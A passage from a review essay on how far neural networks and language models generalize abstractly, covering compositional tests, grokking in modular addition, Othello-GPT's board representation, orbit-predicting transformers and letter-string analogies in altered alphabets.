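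Later work replaced recurrent networks with transformers and separated two abilities that SCAN had mixed. Millière and Buckner call them lexical generalization (putting known words into familiar structures) and structural generalization (building structures that never occurred in training). On artificial tests, standard transformers were nearly perfect at lexical generalization but failed almost completely at structural generalization. In a structural test, for example, a model might be trained on sentences where phrases like "on the table" are attached only to the object, as in "Emma saw the cup on the table", and then have to interpret "The cup on the table broke".

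The tests caused some of these failures. As Millière and Buckner report, Z. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that the formal notation models had to use for their answers contained accidental regularities, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. If a phrase modifies only objects, it always comes late in the sentence, so a model can learn the phrase's position instead of how it modifies an object. When the researchers adjusted the training data to break such links without changing any meanings, standard transformers improved significantly.

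### Training on many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 puzzles, each in its own made-up language. Each puzzle included some phrases with their translations into coloured circles, and the network had to translate a new phrase. Because the words' meanings changed from puzzle to puzzle, it had to work them out from the examples. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test.

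In the human version of the task, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Dax fep" is red red red, "wif blicket dax" is green red green, and "dax kiki lug" is blue red. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue green red green, because "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. After 14 examples, 25 people answered new questions correctly 80.7% of the time. The network scored 82.4% when the software picked answers in proportion to their probability, and 100% when it always picked the most probable one. That was the best of ten training runs; Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9%. GPT-4 scored 58%, and 14% when the examples came in random order.

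The network also made mistakes similar to people's, such as translating every word as a single circle. This is weak evidence that the network and people share a mechanism, because the experimenters had put such mistakes into its training data at about the rate people make them.

Meta-learning also worked on SCAN's "jump" commands, cutting the error rate from 99.27% for an ordinary transformer to 0.22%. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong on the SCAN split with longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test, called COGS.

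Goodale and Mascarenhas then made small changes to the puzzle. They kept the examples but generated 100 new test phrases, and ran each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the word it had to use in a new way meant green, but 16% when it meant yellow. Training had included words for repeating something two to eight times, but the network could not learn a word for repeating it once or nine times. It failed even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. A limit on output length might explain the failure at nine but not the failure at one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle rules of that length.

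Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 puzzles used to check the network during training combined rules in a way that had already appeared in training, ignoring which words and colours stood for what. In one puzzle the network kept confusing "twice" with "thrice".

In Lake and Baroni's supplement, the network scored over 99% on 26 rules absent from training. This seems to conflict with the results above, but those rules had the same form and maximum length as the training rules. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method fails on puzzles unlike those in training. Both sides can therefore agree that the network learned to infer rules within a range set by its training.

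The two pairs of researchers disagree about whether this meets the challenge. Lake and Baroni reply that people, who scored 80.7%, aren't purely algebraic either, and that a model of the mind should reproduce human behaviour, including its flaws. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that competence differs from performance, since a person may get a sentence about Bill wrong because of distraction or a bad experience with someone of that name, and still have the ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the version of the network trained only on correct answers, so imitation of human error does not explain its failures. Nobody has tested people on the new phrases, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, it is hard to imagine an adult who can learn words for "three times" and "five times" but not one for "four times".

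### How transformers bind variables and combine functions

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the structure of a mind's representations. One part of that structure is variable binding, which links a variable to a value so that the same procedure works for any value. Researchers can look for variable binding in a network.

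Wu, Geiger and Millière (*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, 2025) trained the small network mentioned earlier that follows chains of assignments. Given the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, scattered among irrelevant ones, it has to report the value of z. At first it guessed digits and was right 12% of the time. Then it learned to answer with the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start early in the program. Much later its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

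The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so causal interventions provide the stronger evidence. The researchers ran a copy of the program with 8 changed to another digit, then copied the activity at one position in the text from that run into the original run. If the output switched to the new digit, that position was carrying the value. This let them trace the value from the 8 to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and on to the answer. But the network applied the rule of tracing the chain only to some programs. When the number was on the first line, it usually used the earlier shortcut and sent the number straight to the output.

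Millière and Buckner also cite evidence of binding in language models trained on ordinary text. Feng and Steinhardt found that, on some tasks, these models attach matching internal tags to a thing and its attribute to keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies how a transformer learns to combine variable binding with another mechanism that does arithmetic.

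Results have conflicted most on combining, and Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters, then tested them on new sequences. Some sequences that look new do the same thing as old ones. With "banana", for example, keeping only the vowels and then picking the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does picking the most frequent letter first and then keeping it if it is a vowel. Models that had learned to give only the final answer succeeded mainly on sequences with such equivalents in training. Their accuracy was near zero when no test sequence had an equivalent, and 70% or more when all of them did. When the functions were random letter substitutions, which produced no equivalents, the models scored exactly zero, even on sequences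 of two functions.

Models that learned to write out each function's result in turn were nearly perfect on the same substitutions. Their task was easier because their training data showed what each function did, while the other models saw only the combined effect. The models that wrote out each result also became less accurate when a function appeared in a position where it had been rare in training.

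These experiments show that a network can learn, from examples alone, a procedure that works on variables whatever their values. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that such a network merely implements a symbol system. That may be a good reply in a dispute about psychology, but it doesn't support the view that training on data yields only surface patterns, since this network learned its variables from data. Researchers have not yet explained why a network learns a general procedure in one case and a narrow one in another.

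It is also unclear how far the large models recombine what they know, because outsiders can't check which combinations their training text contained. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a fairly small, older model from Meta, further to predict what programs output. The model improved substantially when that training included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but only minimally otherwise. The researchers could not control how real programs differed from one another, so they do not claim that these matching programs explain the whole gain.

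## What small networks learn from modular addition, Othello and planetary orbits

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training text by generating the data themselves and training a small network on it. They then know every example the network learned from and can examine its inner workings in detail. Three such networks have become standard cases: one adds numbers, one predicts moves in the board game Othello, and one predicts the paths of planets. All three learned to predict accurately in the same way language models learn in pretraining, by making the correct next token more probable.

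### Adding numbers around a circle

Modular addition works like addition on a clock. With 12 hours, 8 + 7 is 3, because you subtract 12 when the total goes past it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks of this kind. They found that a network could learn all its training examples while doing no better than chance on examples it hadn't seen, and then, much later in training, get all of those right too. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

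In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. Their clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, such as 100 + 50 = 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

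The method it had learned places the numbers on a circle. Each number a becomes an angle, w × a, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine, the two coordinates of a point on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, w would be 30°. The network then combines the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

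This gives the point for a + b. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. So the score peaks when c equals a + b or differs from it by a full trip around the clock, and the method needs no separate step for subtracting 12 or 113.

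For 8 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, the angles are 240° and 210°. The cosine and sine of 240° are −0.5 and −0.87, and those of 210° are −0.87 and −0.5. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is three steps of 30°. The candidate 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

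With 113 numbers, a single circle gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost level with the right answer's 1. The network separated them more clearly by using five circles at once. Going up by one number means turning 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The two answers eight places away from the right one score 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and those two answers total 1.4 each.

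Nanda and colleagues checked this account with ablations, deleting parts of the network's computation to see what got worse. The network's average error on the test sums, measured by the negative logarithm used in training, was 0.00000024. When they deleted everything from the output except the five circles, the error fell by 70%, so the rest had only added noise. Deleting any one of the five raised the error a lot. Deleting all five from the output raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the hidden layer with formulas built from sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

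This is very strong evidence that a network can learn an algorithm from examples. But the algorithm generalizes only within this task. The network has no token for 113 and cannot add on a clock of any other size. It also doesn't carry digits, so someone who looked inside it only for the method taught in school would have found nothing.

The same analysis explains the delay. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the network's performance came from the five circles at each point in training. The network memorized the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circle method, but its error on the test sums hardly moved. Training also included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorized answers do, so weight decay eventually removed the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumped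 only after that. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never generalized.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and one move can change several of those colours.

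In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. It had no information about the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

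Memorizing games can't explain the low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that start with one of them, C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong. The more complex probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the move list, so they also tried it on an untrained network. There it got about 26% wrong, so the improvement must come from what the trained network had learned.

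To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. The network could not have memorized which moves follow boards that no legal game can produce, but the edit worked on those too, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

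Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probe had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for one for black and white. Recording discs relative to the player about to move is a useful abstraction because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. It also made editing simpler, since adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per position.

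The result holds for more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to the more recent Qwen2.5, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Researchers often call such a representation a world model, though they define the term differently. Millière and Buckner propose a minimal definition, in which a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and that the system depends on to succeed at its task. They treat Othello-GPT as a textbook case.

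### World model or bag of heuristics

A probe can show that the network represents the board, but not how it computes the board. *othellogpt learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on the online forum LessWrong, reports finding many separate rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one procedure for capturing discs. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps the network predict legal moves because corner squares are almost never legal early in a game. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a short general algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only a "bag of independent heuristics".

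This is a serious objection to saying the network learned the rules of Othello. A programmer would write one rule for capturing and apply it in every direction from any square. A rule that covers only A4 to D4 is a poor abstraction, since the same capture one row down needs another rule. Even with 25 million weights, the network also makes mistakes that a short program would not.

Readers of the report defended the network in two ways. One compared it with an ordinary program for checking legal moves. Such a program makes a long series of local checks, which would also look like a heap of unrelated rules if they all ran at once. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate the whole collection. Another reader pointed to the network's design. Each capture depends on earlier captures, so following a game in order can take up to 60 steps, but the network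 has eight layers and cannot feed a finished board back into itself. Quick rules that are usually right may be close to the best that such a design allows.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network works by local rules. In one late layer, short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 units well. The researchers switched off the units for one pattern, such as a diagonal line of discs that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The units therefore do the specific jobs the rules describe. But the network usually still gave the move some probability, so it must have other ways of finding it.

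The Othello network may also have a way of finding legal moves that bypasses its internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg noticed that late in a game, the network often finds the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board becomes fully correct. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal, so cruder methods may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a cruder method.

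"World model" and "bag of heuristics" therefore partly answer different questions. The probes and edits show what the network represents, while the heuristics describe how it computes and uses that representation. The two descriptions conflict if a world model must also be coherent across the whole domain, as some researchers require. Others require that a system can use its model to plan, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates future moves.

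In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn a new task. They gave every possible board a label of 0 or 1 at random, trained each network a little further on some labelled games, and checked its answers for other games. Two games that lead to the same board should get the same answer. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. The trained transformer was also worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.624 against the other's 0.843.

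The trained networks tended to treat two Othello boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the whole board, they often got some discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. So the networks had learned "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on, but did not readily apply what they had learned to other tasks.

### Predicting orbits without a law of force

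Vafa and colleagues used the same approach to test whether a network that predicts planetary orbits well has learned anything like Isaac Newton's law of gravity. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his laws also apply to problems that Kepler's do not, such as falling objects.

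A transformer with 109 million weights trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet. If it already represented masses and distances and used them to predict orbits, it should need few examples to learn this. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Next, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to summarize its predictions. They did this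 for five samples of solar systems, writing m₁ and m₂ for the masses and r for the distance:

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas leave out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure produced Newton's law in every sample.

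Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not the numbers follow one, so the strange and inconsistent formulas mainly show that the network's predictions followed no simple law, not that it learned five different ones. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the comparison model received the planet's mass and the network did not. Positions reveal little about mass, since a heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit move almost identically. But a network that tracked distance and lacked only the mass would still predict weaker forces farther from the sun.

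The experiment doesn't show that transformers can't learn Newton's law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was not whether such models can get from predictions to world models, but "have they done it so far".

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions caused much of the failure. Vafa's transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, each standing for a narrow range of values, rather than as a number. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring points could therefore be as unrelated as any two words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which tokens were close together, which would make it very hard to learn a force that depends on distance. A linear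 probe for the coordinates reached an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on coordinates given as numbers, with random noise added to keep small errors from building up. These networks predicted orbits better than networks using tokens, but whether they represented forces depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian.

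The reason lies in the arithmetic of motion. For a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

A network given only the current and previous positions has to work out the acceleration, which is force divided by mass, to predict the next position. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. This Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's account, and the researchers obtained it by limiting how many past positions the network could use.

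This reply explains much of the original failure but does not overturn the finding. Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, with one planet, one time interval and a sun of the same mass in every example, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on position. Their evidence about forces comes from linear probes rather than interventions. They also did not repeat the test in which a network must learn forces from a few examples.

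Researchers disagree about whether that test is good. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that further training can damage the physics a network has already learned, and recommends using linear probes on the unaltered network instead. This is a reasonable concern when a network does poorly after further training, but a probe alone cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds.

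A network trained on physics can also learn a textbook method. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on harmonic oscillators, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. Physicists can use a formula called a matrix exponential to calculate an oscillator's later position and speed from its current ones. The researchers found this formula represented in the network's activity, and when they altered the representation, the network's predictions changed in the way the formula implies.

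### The same objective, different mechanisms

Training to predict the next token thus produced an algorithm for modular addition, a partial model of the board along with many local rules in Othello, and accurate predictions without a consistent law of force for the planets. The training objective alone did not determine which kind of solution a network learned, and the result can vary even for a single task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a study in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different methods of modular addition. The networks for addition, Othello and orbits were all nearly perfect on new examples of the kind they had trained on, so researchers had to examine the networks' activity, or see what they did with a new task, to find out what each had learned.

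Researchers can also miss a rule that a network has learned. Linear probes for Othello failed until researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In networks trained on modular multiplication, earlier researchers had found a confusing mixture of every possible frequency, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the confusion came from putting the numbers in the wrong order. On a clock with seven numbers, the powers of 3 are, in order, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their places in this list, second and third, and take the fifth entry, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock. Arranging the numbers this way revealed that the networks multiply by adding around a circle.

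## Letter-string analogies with altered alphabets

Outside researchers cannot control the training data of commercial language models, but they can change a task's conventions. One long dispute over such a test concerns a simple puzzle. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

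The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study analogy in a "pure, uncontaminated way", a phrase that Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) quote in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*. Completing "body is to feet as table is to" requires knowledge of bodies and tables, whereas completing a letter string requires little more than knowing the order of the alphabet and being able to tell whether two letters are the same. The difficulty lies in finding a rule and applying it to new material.

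The puzzles can still be hard. With i i j j k k l l, the solver must treat each pair as a unit to get i i j j k k m m. No answer is strictly correct, since i j k e also follows a rule, "make the last letter e". Researchers count as correct the answer they think reflects the more abstract rule, and people generally agree on which one that is.

### GPT-3 and the students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated one or sorting a jumbled string. Some added complications, such as doubled letters, reversed order or a switch from letters to words. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 had no training on the task, but its odds of answering correctly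 were 1.76 times the students' odds. If students got a puzzle right half the time, GPT-3 would get it right 64% of the time. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across 41 kinds.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy, although nobody had trained it to. They had written many of the puzzles from scratch, so the model probably hadn't memorized the answers. But the ordinary alphabet is very common in training text, and a model could predict what follows "i j k" without having a concept of "next" that it could apply to anything else.

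### Changing the alphabet and keeping the rule

Hodel and West raised this kind of objection in *Response* (2023). When they shuffled the alphabet, GPT-3 failed simple puzzles that people could still solve. Wu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such variants counterfactual tasks, meaning familiar tasks with unfamiliar conventions. Their 11 tasks included the altered versions of Python and chess described in the first section.

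Lewis and Mitchell (2024) discuss one such item in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Written without spaces, the alphabet now runs

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

and b f z t changes to b f z n. What does p d i c change to? In this alphabet n comes right after t, so the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, and the answer is p d i s. Someone who found the rule but went back to the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d, and someone who merely copied the new letter would write p d i n. Only the list that determines what comes next has changed. The item therefore separates a concept of succession that works for any ordered list from knowledge of which letters usually follow which.

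Lewis and Mitchell had used such alphabets earlier that year, in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made two alphabets from non-letter symbols. They tested 136 people and three OpenAI models on puzzles without added complications, and showed the relevant alphabet each time. Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about as well with the unfamiliar alphabets as with the ordinary one. The models did worse when letters had moved, and worse still with symbols.

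When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 directly which letter came before or after a given one, it was right at least 93% of the time with every kind of alphabet, so it had not simply misunderstood the new alphabets.

Lewis and Mitchell's larger study, with 263 participants, added harder puzzles, and people's advantage over GPT-4 shrank on them. When a puzzle had one complication, such as reversed order, people's accuracy fell to 35.8% and GPT-4's to 27.1%. People also did much worse when a puzzle combined a complication with a symbol alphabet. They could therefore reliably carry a rule over to a new alphabet only when the rule was easy to see.

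### Whether the models failed at counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, which means counting along a list. Language models were known to count badly, so they might fail these puzzles for that reason even if they can make analogies.

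To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one puzzle, q a h v changed to q a h m. GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet, which were 12, 13, 14, 15 before the change and 12, 13, 14, 17 after, counting from zero. It identified that the last letter had moved two places, and so correctly changed k w b f to k w b t.

GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%) when it used code, about as well as people did. Without code, it got 21.7% right, according to the version published in 2025. Webb and colleagues had not told the model to use code. When they told it not to, its accuracy was 22.5%, so the code was responsible for the improvement. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning in words also helped, but it still did much worse than people.

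Many of the remaining errors were reasonable. In one puzzle, x k l y w became x y l k w. This change puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, but it also swaps the second letter with the fourth. Given h r q a j, a solver who sorts the letters writes j r q a h, and one who swaps the second and fourth writes h a q r j. In the 2024 version, 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed an alternative rule of this kind.

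Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that solving the puzzle with p d i c only requires finding c and seeing what comes next, so nobody needs to know that p is the 21st letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had also deliberately kept arithmetic out of these puzzles, writing that no solution should depend on facts such as t coming eleven letters after i. Lewis and Mitchell add that code helped less where positions were less useful. When GPT-4 had to replace a letter that was out of place, it got none of 20 puzzles right even with code, although 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

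GPT-4's good answers about neighbouring letters support Lewis and Mitchell. But a solver also has to notice, when given t and n, that n follows t in the shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart. One can call this a problem with counting, but it is also a failure to recognize how two things are related, and doing that is a large part of making an analogy. The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could find and apply many of the rules once a program had worked out the positions. It is weaker evidence that the network had a general concept of succession without that help.

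Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that counting cannot explain. In a digit matrix, another of Webb and colleagues' puzzles, the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers. In the original puzzles, the missing cell was always the last one. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original version and 77.1% on the altered one. The kinds of rules stayed the same, but the answer no longer came at the end of the text, which may matter for a system trained to predict what comes next.

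### Children, adults and four models

Stevenson, Mitchell and colleagues gave simple letter-string analogies to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models from 2024. Each puzzle came in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a made-up list of symbols such as *, @, % and !.

| Share of correct answers | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
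| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the Latin alphabet but much worse with symbols. The Latin scores alone would have given the wrong idea of which had the more general ability. The models were worse at naming the letter two places away than the next letter, which fits Webb and colleagues' explanation. But Claude 3.5 could find neighbouring letters about equally well in all three alphabets, and its analogy scores still fell.

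The models had no difficulty with rules about repetition in any of the alphabets. Similarly, GPT-4 did almost as well on the digit matrices when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, scoring 79.2%. They had left out the puzzles in which digits increase, because the symbols had no order. So these models could apply a rule to unfamiliar symbols when they only had to recognize which symbols were the same, but they had much more trouble when they had to use a new order.

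### Reasoning models and misleading symbols

None of these studies included a reasoning model. Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to 10 tokens, too few to write out intermediate steps. Current models routinely write long chains of thought and can often run code, the kind of help that brought GPT-4 up to human level, so the low scores above are weak evidence of how they would perform. No comparable results are available for reasoning models on altered alphabets, and the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

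In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested two early reasoning models on a text version of the matrix puzzles found in IQ tests. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% on the standard puzzles to 17.0% on a harder set, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The harder puzzles had longer rows, a wider range of values and added uncertainty about what each cell contained. A drop on a well-designed altered alphabet might show that a model lacked the rules, but this drop does not, because three things changed at once.

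In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task. They told the models to expect a calculation in new symbols and supplied a key with a replacement for each digit and sign. In one version, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. With the rest of the key, the sum 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer is 40896, in digits or in the new symbols.

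GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, always treated the task as a sum. Of the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 sometimes answered the question about France instead, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave a confused response with no clear answer. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that chains of thought may strengthen a model's reliance on familiar associations.

The result shows that training for reasoning does not guarantee that a model will stick to an explicit rule when the symbols suggest something else. It is poor evidence that the models could not manipulate symbols at all, because the four models together attempted the sum about 99% of the time when the replacements were nonsense, random words or an ordinary statement. De Leeuw and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and people experience such interference too. For example, they are slower to name the colour of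 the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue.

### Invented languages described only in words

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for successes instead of failures. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, they described invented languages to models without giving any sample sentences. The languages combined features that are rare or absent in real ones, so following familiar word patterns would often have produced the wrong output. In some tasks, the models had to translate text into the invented language, and the researchers checked the results against an answer key. In others, the instructions overrode the usual relations between the meanings of words.

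The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five systems: GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, Qwen with chain of thought, and Qwen without it. For every rule, at least one system clearly followed the instructions, and for most rules, most systems did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues use these results against a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, on which superficial regularities, such as which words occur together, are enough to explain what models do. Some clear successes are enough for their argument, because familiar patterns alone are very unlikely to produce an exact translation that runs against them. Failures on other attempts show that the ability is unreliable, but they don't explain the successes away. The argument does not rule out weaker versions of the view. Descriptions of real grammars, codes and word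 games may have taught a model procedures for rearranging words, which it then applied here. That would still be abstraction, but of a more limited kind than inventing a procedure for a new problem. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction exists, not that the models understand or reason as people do.

### A mechanism for abstract rules

If a language model applies rules to arbitrary symbols, something in the network must represent the rule separately from the symbols. Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a mechanism in an open model from Meta's Llama family, using patterns of repetition. For example, after "cat pen cat" and "sun box sun", the next word after "key hat" should be "key", because the pattern is A B A, where A and B can be any words. If the examples followed the pattern A B B instead, the answer would be "hat".

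The mechanism has three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and record their roles, A or B, in place of the words themselves.
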